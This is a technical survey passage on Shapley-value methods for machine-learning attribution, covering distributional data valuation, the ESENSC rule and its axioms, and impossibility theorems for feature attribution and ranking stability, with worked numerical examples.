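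GP-SHAP applies only to Gaussian processes and has to estimate the conditional averages. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2025) avoids this estimation for models that are sums of separate effects and interactions. It defines v(S) as the sum of the terms that involve only features in S. Each term is then a random Möbius coefficient a(T), and the stochastic Shapley value of feature i is the sum of a(T)/|T| over the sets T that contain i, as in the ordinary formula. A recursive algorithm computes the exact means and variances of these values in time that grows with the square of the number of features. A separate algorithm attributes the variance of the prediction to the features. The speed depends on building the model in this form from the start.

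### A training example in many datasets

Data valuation has a different problem with randomness. The Shapley value of a training example depends on the rest of the dataset, so a seller and a buyer with different data can disagree about what the same example is worth. Adding one new example can also change every other value. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, therefore average over datasets. Let v(S) again be the performance of a model trained on S, D the distribution the data come from, and m the dataset size. The distributional Shapley value of an example z is

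ν(z) = E[ φ(z) in the dataset B ∪ {z} ],

where B consists of m − 1 independent draws from D. The value is a single number, unlike the distributional value of a feature.

The Shapley value gives equal weight to every subset size, and a random subset of independent draws is itself a set of independent draws. So ν(z) is the average gain from adding z to a fresh random dataset whose size is equally likely to be anything from 0 to m − 1. A simpler way to estimate ν(z) is therefore to draw such datasets and use each of them for every example.

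Estimating an average shows what the values look like. Let R² be the mean squared distance of a data point from the true average, and let v(S) be R² minus the squared error of the sample average, with v(∅) = 0. A point at distance r from the true average then has the value

ν(z) = (1/m) · [ R²·(1 − 1/m) + C·(R² − r²) ],

where C = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/m². (Ghorbani and colleagues' appendix has a sign error that makes C too large.) For m = 100, a point at the true average is worth 0.026·R², a point at the typical distance R is worth 0.0099·R², and points beyond about 1.27·R have negative values.

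Symmetry, null player and linearity carry over exactly, because averaging preserves them. Efficiency holds only on average. The expected value of a random example is 1/m times the expected total, E[v(B)] − v(∅), where B now has m examples. For a particular dataset, the sum of the values can be far from the actual total. If 100 points all lay at the true average, their values would sum to 2.6·R², although no dataset is worth more than R². Payments for data based on these values may therefore not match the gain.

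Ghorbani and colleagues also restate Shapley's uniqueness theorem with only symmetry, null player and linearity, leaving out efficiency. Those three axioms don't determine the Shapley value uniquely, because the Banzhaf value also satisfies them.

### How stable the values are

In return for exact efficiency, the values become more stable. Suppose that replacing one example z by another, z′, in a training set of size k changes performance by at most β(k) times the distance between them. Ghorbani and colleagues prove two bounds:

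- The values of z and z′ differ by at most their distance times the average of β(k) over k from 1 to m.
- The values of one example under two data distributions differ by at most (2/m)·Σ k·β(k), summed over k from 1 to m − 1, times the Wasserstein distance between the distributions. (This is the least average distance one must move the data to turn one distribution into the other.)

They show that some regularised models satisfy the condition with β(k) = c/k for a constant c. The bound for similar examples then shrinks almost as fast as 1/m, and the values themselves typically shrink at about the same rate. The bound for similar distributions stays close to 2c times the Wasserstein distance however large m is, so for large datasets it is informative only when the distributions are nearly identical. For the regularised models, the distance between examples with different labels is infinite,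 so the theorem guarantees nothing about a mislabelled copy of an example.

### Pricing data before a sale

Stability also makes the values faster to estimate, because values computed for a few examples can be used to predict the rest. Ghorbani and colleagues combined this prediction with more frequent sampling of small training sets, where each example makes more difference, and reduced the computation by a factor of 500. They valued 50,000 images from CIFAR-10 by computing the values of 1,000 and interpolating. Removing the half with the highest values lowered a classifier's accuracy from 77% to 68%. On medical and income data, removing high-value examples lowered accuracy much faster than removing random ones, even with the quickest estimates.

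Their main application is pricing data for a broker who can't see what the buyers already own. On four datasets, buyers held 100 or 500 examples and the broker offered the same number of new ones. The broker's distributional values generally ranked the new examples much as the buyers' own Shapley values did, with rank correlations of about 0.6 in weaker cases, and the two sets of values gave nearly the same total price. In one dataset they examined in detail, buying in the broker's order improved the model about as quickly as buying in the buyer's own order.

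In these tests, the buyers' data came from the same source as the broker's. A hospital with unusual patients might value the same records quite differently. The method also assumes that everyone agrees on the task, the learning algorithm and the measure of performance, which Ghorbani and colleagues consider its main limitation.

Later in 2020, Kwon, Rivas and Zou derived formulas for distributional Shapley values in linear regression, binary classification and density estimation (*Efficient Computation and Analysis of Distributional Shapley Values*). The formulas make estimation several orders of magnitude faster and show directly how an example's value depends on its characteristics.

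### Many owners and fresh samples

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, keep the ordinary Shapley value and ask what happens to one owner's dataset as more owners join, each drawn independently from the same population. They assume that performance depends smoothly on the mix of pooled data. With K owners, the value of owner i approaches

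(n_i·c_i / n̄) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1)) / K,

where n_i is the size of the owner's dataset and n̄ is the average size. The signal c_i measures how much performance would improve, to a first approximation, if the pooled data shifted towards this owner's data. The average error is of order 1/K, while the main term is of order (log K)/K when c_i is not zero.

This is another reason to expect similar prices in different large datasets, since the main term does not depend on which other owners joined. But the relative error shrinks only as 1/log K. The main term also averages to zero over the population, because the owners' deviations from the average data cancel when weighted by dataset size. It therefore describes how value shifts between owners with unusual data, and the total that efficiency requires them to share is in the smaller remainder.

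An average can also hide how much a payment varies. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, consider hospitals that each supply a new random sample of 500 patient records whenever a buyer asks. Each request creates an ordinary game, but its Shapley values depend on the samples drawn, so Jia and Pei estimate their mean and variance. If each hospital adds w·X to the total, where w is a fixed weight and X has mean μ and variance σ², its Shapley value has mean w·μ and variance w²·σ². Two hospitals can then have the same mean but different variances, which makes one riskier than the other for a buyer who purchases only once.

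Efficiency holds in every round, so the average values sum to the average total. However, the method requires a lot of data because each round uses new samples from every provider. Jia and Pei reduce the amount by drawing a pool of records once and resampling from it, which requires more local computation and introduces some error because the pool is finite. If they also estimate each round's Shapley values from a sample of orderings, the measured variance includes that sampling error and overstates how much the true values vary.

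*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) considers the same training noise as Data Banzhaf, but studies how the training data affect the whole distribution of a model's outputs over repeated runs. Its method does not use Shapley values. It can find training examples that greatly change this distribution while barely changing its mean. A score based on average performance would miss these examples.

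## ESENSC, a rule that reads few feature subsets

Hiraki, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, propose a rule that avoids the exponential number of evaluations needed for exact Shapley values. For d features, it evaluates v on only 2d + 2 subsets: the empty set, the full set, each feature alone, and each set with a single feature missing. With 20 features, that is 42 of the 1,048,576 subsets. They make this restriction to few subsets an axiom and prove that only one rule satisfies it together with four other axioms.

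### The formula

The name ESENSC combines the abbreviations of two older rules from cooperative game theory, equal surplus (ES) and egalitarian non-separable contribution (ENSC). ES starts by giving each feature what it adds when it arrives first, v({i}) − v(∅), while ENSC starts with what it adds when it arrives last, v(N) − v(N∖{i}). Each rule then splits the rest of the total equally among all the features. Condevaux, Harispe and Mussard (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Alternatives to Shapley-based Attribution Methods*, had already applied ES and their own related rule, FESP, to image and text classifiers, and reported better attribution maps than existing methods.

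ESENSC begins with the midpoint of the two contributions,

m(i) = ½·[ v({i}) − v(∅) ] + ½·[ v(N) − v(N∖{i}) ].

The midpoints rarely sum to the right total, so there is a remainder to share out. If every feature takes an equal part of it, a feature with no effect gets a non-zero attribution, which violates the null player axiom. Hiraki and colleagues therefore restrict the sharing to active features, meaning those for which at least one of the two contributions is non-zero. With A for the set of active features,

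ESENSC(i) = m(i) + (1/|A|) · [ v(N) − v(∅) − Σ m(j) ] if i is active, and 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over all features j. In the three-way model F with c = 6, each feature adds 1 when it comes first and 7 when it comes last, so its midpoint is 4. The midpoints sum to 12 and the output is 9, so each feature gives back 1 and ends with 3, which is also its Shapley value.

Hiraki and colleagues considered dividing the total in proportion to the contributions instead. This can badly distort the attributions when contributions have opposite signs. If two features are worth 10 and −9 alone and 15 together, the proportional rule gives them 150 and −135.

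### Five axioms

Efficiency and null player are the same as in Shapley's theorem. The other three axioms are:

- **Restricted differential marginality**: take two games v and w with the same active features, including i and j. If v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) = w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither, then φ(i) − φ(j) is the same in both games.
- **Intermediate inessential game**: if the midpoints already sum to v(N) − v(∅), each feature gets its midpoint.
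- **Information parsimony**: if v(S) = w(S) for all subsets of size 0, 1, d − 1 and d, the two games have the same attributions.

Restricted differential marginality means that the difference between two active features' attributions depends only on the difference between their contributions. The unrestricted version also applies to inactive features, and Casajus proved in 2011 that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies it together with efficiency and null player.

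Hiraki and colleagues defend the midpoint as a compromise. If only the members of a set may share its joint effect, a pessimist would expect only the feature's own coefficient, v({i}) − v(∅). An optimist would hope for that coefficient plus every joint effect that involves the feature, which total v(N) − v(N∖{i}).

With four or more features, the Shapley value violates both the intermediate inessential game axiom and parsimony. A weaker axiom, pairwise interaction splitting, can replace the first. It requires that if a(T) = 0 for every set T of three or more features, then φ(i) = a({i}) + ½·Σ a({i,j}), summed over the other features j. The weaker axiom is enough because, whenever the midpoints sum to the total, one can change v on the middle-sized subsets until only pairwise interactions remain, and by parsimony the attributions stay the same. The Shapley value satisfies pairwise interaction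 splitting, efficiency, null player and restricted differential marginality, so with this replacement parsimony is the only axiom it violates.

The case for parsimony is practical. Efficiency requires v(∅) and v(N), and testing whether a feature might be a null player requires at least one comparison with and without it. Reusing v(∅) or v(N) in that comparison means only one new evaluation per feature. But this argument supports only d + 2 evaluations in total. The use of both v(∅) and v(N) for every feature comes from the intermediate inessential game axiom, not from minimizing the number of evaluations.

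### The theorem and its exception

Hiraki and colleagues prove that ESENSC is the only rule satisfying all five axioms if the number of features is not three and at least one feature is active. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose feature i is inactive. One can change v on subsets of size 2 to d − 2 so that i becomes a true null player. The null player axiom gives it zero in the new game, and parsimony carries the zero back to the old one.
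2. If the midpoints sum to the total, the intermediate inessential game axiom gives every feature its midpoint.
3. If they do not, add one constant to v for all subsets of size d − 1 and d, chosen to make the sum right. The midpoints stay the same, and so does the gap between any two features' contributions. By restricted differential marginality, active features' attributions therefore differ by exactly as much as their midpoints.
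4. Efficiency fixes the one remaining unknown, the equal amount added to each active feature's midpoint.

They also show that each axiom is necessary, by giving five other rules that each violate just one.

Step 1 fails with three features because the sizes 0, 1, d − 1 and d cover all eight subsets, leaving no middle-sized subsets to change, so parsimony excludes nothing. Uniqueness itself also fails, since the Shapley value satisfies all five axioms too, though Hiraki and colleagues present the problem as a gap in their proof. With three features, the midpoints sum to the total only if there is no three-way interaction, and each Shapley value then equals the midpoint. The two rules agree on three features unless an inactive feature affects v. Suppose v is 1 for {1,2} and 0 for every other subset. The Shapley values are 1/6, 1/6 and −1/3. Only feature 3 is active, because removing it from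 the full set raises v, so it must receive the whole total of 0, and ESENSC gives 0, 0 and 0.

Parsimony has no effect until there are four features, when it excludes the six pairs. With four features, raising v({1,2}) by 6 raises the Shapley values of features 1 and 2 by 0.5 each and lowers those of the other two by 0.5 each, but it doesn't change the ESENSC values.

Requiring an active feature excludes some simple games. Suppose a game has four features and its value is 1 when at least two are present and 0 otherwise. Adding one feature to the empty set leaves the value at 0, and removing one from the full set leaves it at 1, so no feature is active. The other axioms would give every feature zero, but efficiency requires the attributions to total 1, so no rule can satisfy all the axioms. Hiraki and colleagues reply that games from real data almost always have an active feature. That is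 plausible for a model with a continuous output, but less so for a classifier explained through its final label, because removing any one feature may well leave the label unchanged.

### A three-way interaction and a bystander

Add a fourth feature to F that takes no part in the interaction:

v = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + 6·x1·x2·x3.

| | Arrives first | Arrives last | Midpoint | ESENSC | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
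| Features 1, 2 and 3, each | 1 | 7 | 4 | 3.25 | 3 |
| Feature 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Sum over all four | 4 | 22 | 13 | 10 | 10 |

The midpoints sum to 3 more than the output, so the rule subtracts 0.75 from each one. Feature 4 adds exactly 1 to every subset, but its credit falls from 1 to 0.25 because of an interaction that doesn't involve it.

In terms of Möbius coefficients, a feature's midpoint includes half of every joint effect that involves the feature. If all joint effects are between pairs, the halves add up to the full effects, so there is no remainder and ESENSC equals the Shapley value. For a larger set T, the members' shares together exceed the joint effect a(T) by (|T|/2 − 1)·a(T). The Shapley value in effect subtracts this excess from the members of T, whereas ESENSC subtracts it from all active features. The two rules therefore also agree when T is the only source of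 value, as in a unanimity game.

Linearity is the Shapley axiom that ESENSC violates. The attributions are 3, 3, 3 and 0 for F alone, and 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the term x4. Linearity requires the attributions for the combined game to be their sum, 3, 3, 3 and 1, but ESENSC gives 3.25, 3.25, 3.25 and 0.25. This happens because the formula divides by the number of active features, which changes when we combine the games. The same example violates the stricter null player axiom, which requires feature 4 to get exactly 1.

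Stronger interactions make this worse. If 12 replaces 6, feature 4 gets 1 − 12/8 = −0.5 even though it always raises the output. ESENSC is also discontinuous. If the fourth term is ε·x4, feature 4 gets ε − 0.75 for any non-zero ε, however small, and 0 when ε is exactly zero. A decision tree may leave a feature out completely, but a neural network usually gives even an irrelevant feature a tiny effect, which is enough to make it active.

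Sharing the remainder among all the features would restore linearity but violate the null player axiom. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) had already derived that rule in closed form in *Shaping Up SHAP*, by solving KernelSHAP's regression using only the subsets with one feature present or one missing. They showed that it satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity. If F has a fourth feature that the model ignores, the rule gives that feature −0.75. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, so any rule that needs less computation has to give up one of them.

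### Accuracy and running time

Hiraki and colleagues trained a neural network and XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, to predict California house prices from eight features. They added columns of random noise to create versions of the dataset with 10, 12, 14 and 16 features. For each version, they computed exact Shapley values and compared each method's attributions with them, averaging the absolute differences and dividing by the standard deviation of the predictions.

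ESENSC came about as close to the exact values as Permutation SHAP, which averages over sampled orderings. Hiraki and colleagues report that the feature rankings also agreed closely. With 16 features, Permutation SHAP used 330 evaluations of v, while ESENSC needs 34. For the neural network, ES and ENSC were much less accurate alone than combined. The proportional rules had large errors with both models.

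Two of the comparisons are weaker than they look. KernelSHAP had by far the largest error on the neural network, which Hiraki and colleagues attribute to sampling. But Kelodjou and colleagues cite a recommended budget of 2d + 2,048 evaluations, and eight features have only 256 subsets, so KernelSHAP should have been nearly exact with that budget. ESENSC also compared favourably with TreeSHAP on the XGBoost model. But Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) point out in *Shapley Values* that TreeSHAP can use a different value function from the sampling methods, so part of its deviation may come from computing Shapley values for a different game.

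The timing tests went up to 512 features. ESENSC's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of features and stayed far below that of Permutation SHAP. Its accuracy at that size is unknown, because nobody can compute the exact values by enumeration. Even at 16 features, half the columns were noise, and Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge that noise features tend to lower their error measure by diluting the average.

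Kelodjou and colleagues tested their version more widely, on five datasets with three kinds of model each. They measured agreement with the exact Shapley values by R², where 0 means no better than giving every feature the same attribution. The average R² was at least 0.94 in eight of the fifteen cases, but it was −0.07 for a support vector machine that classified dry beans and 0.02 for a random forest on credit card data. The random forest figure rests on only ten predictions. The rank correlation for that random forest was 0.64, so roughly 18% of feature pairs were in the wrong order. Kelodjou and colleagues describe the rankings as almost the same, which is too generous for the worst cases. Whether ESENSC would do better in those cases depends on how many features are inactive, since the two rules are identical when all features are active.

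### Choosing subsets by axiom or by sampling

A sampling method estimates the Shapley value, and its error shrinks as it evaluates more subsets. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that the typical error of the standard estimators falls with the square root of the sample size, and they derive formulas for it, so users can attach a margin of error to each attribution. ESENSC has no sampling error. Its value of 0.25 for feature 4 is exact under its own axioms, and evaluating v on the pairs would not change it.

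Fixing the subsets ensures that the same prediction always gets the same explanation. By contrast, when Kelodjou and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one dry bean, with 200 evaluations per run, only 74% of the features that appeared in the top four in any run appeared there in every run.

Sampling can also require few evaluations. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that averaging the credits from one ordering and its reverse, which takes about 2d evaluations, gives exact Shapley values when there are no interactions larger than pairwise, as ESENSC does. The average is also exact for any feature whose interactions are at most pairwise and that never interacts with the features in larger interactions. In the four-feature example, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives features 1 to 4 credits of 1, 1, 7 and 1, and the reverse gives them 7, 1, 1 and 1, so the averages are 4, 1, 4 and 1. Feature 4 gets its correct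 value from eight evaluations, two fewer than ESENSC uses. But the three interchangeable features get unequal credit, which depends on the order drawn and evens out only over many orderings. ESENSC gives those three equal credit, though it gives feature 4, the bystander, the wrong Shapley value.

KernelSHAP benefits from a similar pairing. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) prove that sampling each subset together with its complement gives exactly the same estimates as fitting a model with every pairwise interaction. Their method adds larger interactions to the fit and still converges to the exact Shapley values as the sample approaches all 2^d subsets.

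For someone who wants Shapley values, paired sampling handles pairwise interactions with a similar number of evaluations to ESENSC and can improve with more. ESENSC suits someone who needs a repeatable answer from few evaluations and accepts its axioms. That person has no reason to treat distance from the Shapley value as error, although Hiraki and colleagues do so in their experiments.

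## Whether the new axioms escape the impossibility theorems

ESENSC and the earlier proposals differ in how they divide v, but two theorems limit what their results can show. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of attributions cannot reliably show how a prediction responds when a feature changes. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that rankings of correlated features cannot both reflect each trained model and stay stable across retraining. A method can fall outside a theorem's conditions and still fail at the same task, so each proposal needs to be checked against the conditions and tested on the task.

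### What an attribution reveals about nearby inputs

People often take a positive attribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero attribution to mean that the feature has no effect. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule made no difference to patients' survival.

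Two small models show what can go wrong. Each has one feature, spread evenly between −2 and 2, and we want to explain its output when the feature is 0. The outputs follow straight lines between the values in the table.

| Feature value | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Model B | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −6 | −0.5 |

Near the input, model A's output rises with the feature and model B's falls. Both models output 0 at the input and −0.5 on average, so the feature's attribution is 0.5 in both. That is the correct difference from the average, but it doesn't show whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases.

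The general theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness**: the attributions sum to f(x) − E[f(X)], which is efficiency under marginal averaging.
- **Linearity**, in a narrower sense than Shapley's: if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets what it would get in a model consisting of its own function alone.

The two properties together determine the attributions of every additive model. Feature j gets f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)], where f_j is the feature's term in the model. Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

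Now suppose a user has to decide, from the attributions alone, whether the output rises near x (the null hypothesis) or falls. Specificity is the probability that the user accepts the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the alternative is true. Each is taken for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

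which is what a coin toss achieves. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours near x.

The proof starts with a behaviour near x and a target attribution, and extends the function outside the neighbourhood with straight lines. Changing their slopes changes E[f_j(X_j)] without affecting the behaviour near x, so some slope produces the target. Doing this for two opposite behaviours gives two models with the same attributions, like A and B. If the user rejects the null hypothesis with probability h after seeing those attributions, specificity is at most 1 − h and sensitivity is at most h. By the same construction, two models that behave identically near x can have any two attributions.

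The construction requires some data outside the neighbourhood and a model class that contains these piecewise linear functions, such as ReLU networks of moderate size but not linear models. The theorem rules out a test that works for every model in the class, but it does not show how often attributions are misleading for the models people train in practice.

A simpler family of models, a·x² − x, gives some idea of the average case. Here a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the feature has mean 0 and mean square 0.7. At x = 1, the output rises with the feature when a is above 0.5, but the attribution is positive only when a is above 3.3, so its sign is misleading for about 31% of these models. Bilodeau and colleagues derive a range of 25% to 50% for families of this kind. Their proof assumes that the feature's mean is zero, but their statement of the result omits this condition.

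### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attributions on two tasks, using five tabular and three image datasets. One task was recourse, which here meant deciding whether to raise or lower a feature to increase the output. The other was detecting features to which the output was unusually sensitive. For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test inputs. They found the right answers by moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recording the output.

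SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The experiments also tested three methods that do not satisfy completeness: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model near the input). These sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to random.

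This is evidence that a different set of axioms can make explanations more useful for a particular task, though the three methods also differ from SHAP in using only the model's behavior near the input. It doesn't show that the explanations are more useful to people, because every decision came from applying a fixed threshold to the attribution. Heskes and colleagues likewise left whether people find causal explanations more natural to be tested in user studies.

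The gradient has no general guarantee either. Bilodeau and colleagues state that it detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes without error, but in their proof, how small the changes must be depends on the model. Within any fixed neighbourhood of the input, a model can be flat at the input and rise steeply a little further away, so its gradient is zero even though the model is sensitive to changes in that neighbourhood.

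The approach Bilodeau and colleagues can guarantee is to run the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output can change by at most one unit per unit of the feature, and we want to detect a change of 0.01 in the output somewhere within 0.05 of the feature's current value. About a dozen random evaluations will detect it with over 90% probability. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together, and they put it at roughly 20,000 for ten features.

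### Checking the proposals

If we add features to models A and B that both models ignore and that are independent of the first feature, then under marginal averaging, v(S) in both models is 0 for every subset S that contains the first feature and −0.5 for every other subset. A and B therefore have the same game, so any rule that takes only v as input gives them the same attributions, whatever axioms it satisfies.

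| Proposal | Complete? | Linear in the narrower sense? | Separates A from B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric, marginal averaging | yes | yes | no |
| Asymmetric, conditional averaging | yes | if features are independent | no |
| Causal | yes | if no feature affects another | no |
| Banzhaf, marginal averaging | no | yes | no |
| Distributional | on average | on average | no |
| ESENSC | yes | yes | no |

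Banzhaf values are not complete, so the theorem as stated does not cover them, but its proof still applies because the models it constructs are additive. In an additive model, adding feature j to any subset changes the subset's value by the same amount, f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)]. Every semivalue is a weighted average of these changes, so it equals the Shapley value for these models.

ESENSC also equals the Shapley value on additive models, so the theorem applies to it if the target attribution is changed from zero to any other value, such as the 0.5 in A and B. The change is needed because the target of zero used by Bilodeau and colleagues can leave no feature active, and Hiraki and colleagues define ESENSC only for games with an active feature.

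A distributional value is a probability distribution, so it falls outside the theorem's definition of an attribution. To apply it to A and B, we can convert each model's output f into a probability, 0.5 + f/20. In both models, learning the feature then raises the probability of a 1 from 0.475 to 0.5. The feature changes the output from 0 to 1 with probability 0.025 and never from 1 to 0, so the full distribution is no more informative here than its mean. Distributional Shapley values score training examples, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

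Correlated features are a harder case. Under conditional averaging or a causal game, a feature can receive credit for another feature's function, which violates the narrower linearity condition. Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for conditional Shapley values but leave the proof to later work. Their construction extends fairly easily to two features and a model that uses only the first. The game now involves one more average, the expected output when only the second feature is known or set. Adjusting the slopes of the two lines on either side of the neighbourhood is normally enough to match both averages. It can fail when the second feature nearly determines the first, because the added average then covers only nearby values and carries some information about the model's behaviour there.

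Causal values measure the effect of setting a feature to its present value, including the effects of that feature on others. They are still not enough for recourse, because a loan applicant deciding whether to raise their income needs to know the effect of changing it.

Giving up completeness does make success possible. Consider the rule

φ(j) = f(x with x_j raised by 0.5) − f(x with x_j lowered by 0.5).

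This attribution method is linear, gives zero to features the model ignores, and assigns 1 in model A and −1 in model B. It distinguishes the two models because it compares the outputs on either side of the input. The Banzhaf value instead compares outputs at the feature's current value with outputs averaged over all the values that feature takes in the data.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) keeps linearity in the full sense and adds a continuity condition, which requires that attributions change only slightly when the model's output changes only slightly at every input. Every attribution that meets both conditions is a weighted integral of the model's output over possible inputs, so what it can detect depends on where the weights lie. The rule above puts weights of +1 and −1 on two nearby inputs. One of the paper's examples instead averages the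 output over all inputs that share the feature's present value, which gives 0 for both A and B.

They also prove that, for smooth models, any complete, linear method that assigns zero to unused features gives attributions equal to the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method is not too sensitive to changes in the model, the model's curvature limits that remainder. Attributions are therefore a good guide to local behaviour when the model is nearly linear, which is the case the impossibility theorem excludes.

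### What interaction scores add

Interaction indices are also computed from v, which is the same for A and B, so they cannot distinguish the two models. Each index gives the first feature 0.5 and every pair zero in both models, except joint Shapley values, which distribute the 0.5 differently but still give A and B the same scores. The extra scores can only help with questions about v itself, such as the effect of removing a feature.

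The counterfactuality principle in Naudot and colleagues' guide to power indices requires a feature's attribution to have the same sign as v(N) − v(N∖{i}), the effect of adding the feature to all the others, and to be zero when that effect is zero. They show that the Shapley value violates this principle in a three-feature game where v is 1 for {1} and {2,3} and 0 for every other subset. Removing feature 1 from the full set raises v from 0 to 1, so the principle requires its attribution to be negative. But feature 1 contributes 1 when it is added first and −1 when it is added last, and these cancel, so its Shapley value is zero. The other features' contributions also cancel, so their Shapley values are zero too. The Banzhaf and ESENSC values are also all zero in this game.

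Here the pair scores do supply what is missing. The game has no three-way term, so n-Shapley, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap agree at order 2:

| Set | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The three scores that involve feature 1 sum to −1, which is its effect on the full set. If a model has interactions of a higher order than the explanation, such sums may be wrong.

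No efficient rule for single features can satisfy the counterfactuality principle in every game. The four-feature game that ESENSC cannot handle is a counterexample. Removing any one feature leaves the game's value at 1, so the principle requires all four attributions to be zero, but efficiency requires them to sum to 1. Leave-one-out satisfies the principle by definition but is not efficient. Naudot and colleagues prove that Shapley and Banzhaf values satisfy the principle when adding a feature always raises v, since both are averages of marginal contributions, which are then all positive. Few models meet this condition.

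### When identical treatment leads to unequal credit

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also find a conflict among four properties that each look reasonable: sensitivity, linearity, completeness relative to a fixed baseline, and strong symmetry. Sensitivity requires that a feature the model never uses get zero attribution. Strong symmetry requires that two features get equal attributions at every input if swapping their values never changes the model's output.

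Taimeskhanov and Garreau show the conflict with a sum of two step functions, but the model x1 + x2 also shows it. With a baseline of (0,0) and the input (3,1), the first three properties give the features 3 and 1, while strong symmetry requires 2 and 2. Shapley's axioms do not conflict, because his symmetry axiom applies to v. At this input, adding the first feature to a subset always raises v by 3 and adding the second always raises it by 1, so his axiom does not require equal credit.

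A weaker form of symmetry requires equal attributions only when the two features have the same value at the input. This requirement is compatible with the other properties if the features also have the same value at the baseline. But with a baseline of (0,1) and an input of (2,2), the attributions would have to be 2 and 1.

In Merrick and Taly's moving company example, two features that the model treated identically got attributions of 0.05 and 0.45, which seemed to violate strong symmetry. Changing the Shapley axioms does not resolve that complaint. On x1 + x2 with this baseline, the asymmetric, Banzhaf and ESENSC values are also 3 and 1. Strong symmetry seems the easiest of the four properties to give up, since equal attributions would hide that the first feature contributed three times as much as the second.

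### Rankings that change with retraining

The theorem of Caraker and colleagues is about a feature's overall importance in a model, such as the average size of its Shapley values, and about what happens to the ranking of features when someone trains the model again. They define three properties of a ranking:

- **Faithful**: whenever a model gives feature j a larger attribution than feature k, the ranking places j above k.
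- **Stable**: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- **Complete**: the ranking decides every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with attributions summing to the output.)

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, named after the observation that many models can fit the same data equally well. It holds if, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first feature has the larger attribution and another in which the second does.

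The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it places one of two features above the other, say j above k. Because it is stable, it keeps this order even for a model in which k has the larger attribution. But faithfulness to that model requires k above j, which is a contradiction.

Faithfulness and stability contradict each other even without completeness, because faithfulness to the model that favours j already requires placing j above k. A tie does not resolve the contradiction, because it is unfaithful to both models under the definition above. The advice to "pick two" of the three properties therefore requires a weaker definition, under which a faithful ranking may contain ties but never reverses a model's order. Caraker and colleagues measure unfaithfulness in this weaker sense, under which any two of the properties are compatible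 but all three are not.

They checked their work in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The formalisation contains 305 theorems, uses 16 axioms and has no unfinished proofs. While writing it, they found two inconsistencies in their original assumptions. The central theorem uses none of the 16 axioms but takes the Rashomon property as a hypothesis. The formal proof therefore confirms that the conclusion follows from that property, but not that real training procedures have it.

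The argument for the property is based on symmetry. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model gives an equally accurate model with the two attributions exchanged. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that one step, showing that training almost never gives the two features exactly equal attributions, is informal. Correlation alone is not enough, since a feature with a clearly stronger effect may rank first every time.

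Their numerical predictions need further assumptions about how boosted trees choose features. At a correlation of 0.9, the theory predicts that the tree model uses the dominant feature 5.26 times as often as another feature in its group, but the measured ratio was 1.90 for trees of depth 6. The instability appears to be common, since they found it in 68% of 77 public datasets.

SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to describe the earlier theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that the two cannot coexist.

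### Which rankings survive

The ranking theorem does not assume Shapley's axioms, so it covers every rule whose attributions have the Rashomon property. The earlier example of a gene that affects a disease state shows which rules have this property. Suppose both variables have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and retraining can produce either a model that outputs the gene value or an equally accurate one that outputs the disease state. The table gives the standard deviation of each credit across patients as a measure of overall importance.

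| Rule | Gene-only model: gene, disease | Disease-only model: gene, disease | Does the order flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, marginal | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | yes |
| Shapley, conditional | 0.63, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.63 | yes |
| Causal Shapley | 1, 0 | 0.45, 0.63 | yes |
| Asymmetric, conditional, gene first | 1, 0 | 0.90, 0.44 | no |

With only two features, Banzhaf and ESENSC values equal Shapley values, so the feature order flips under them as well. Ranking a single model's features by any of these rules gives a faithful and complete ranking, but it may change when the model is retrained. Conditional averaging narrows the gap between the features, but the ranking doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

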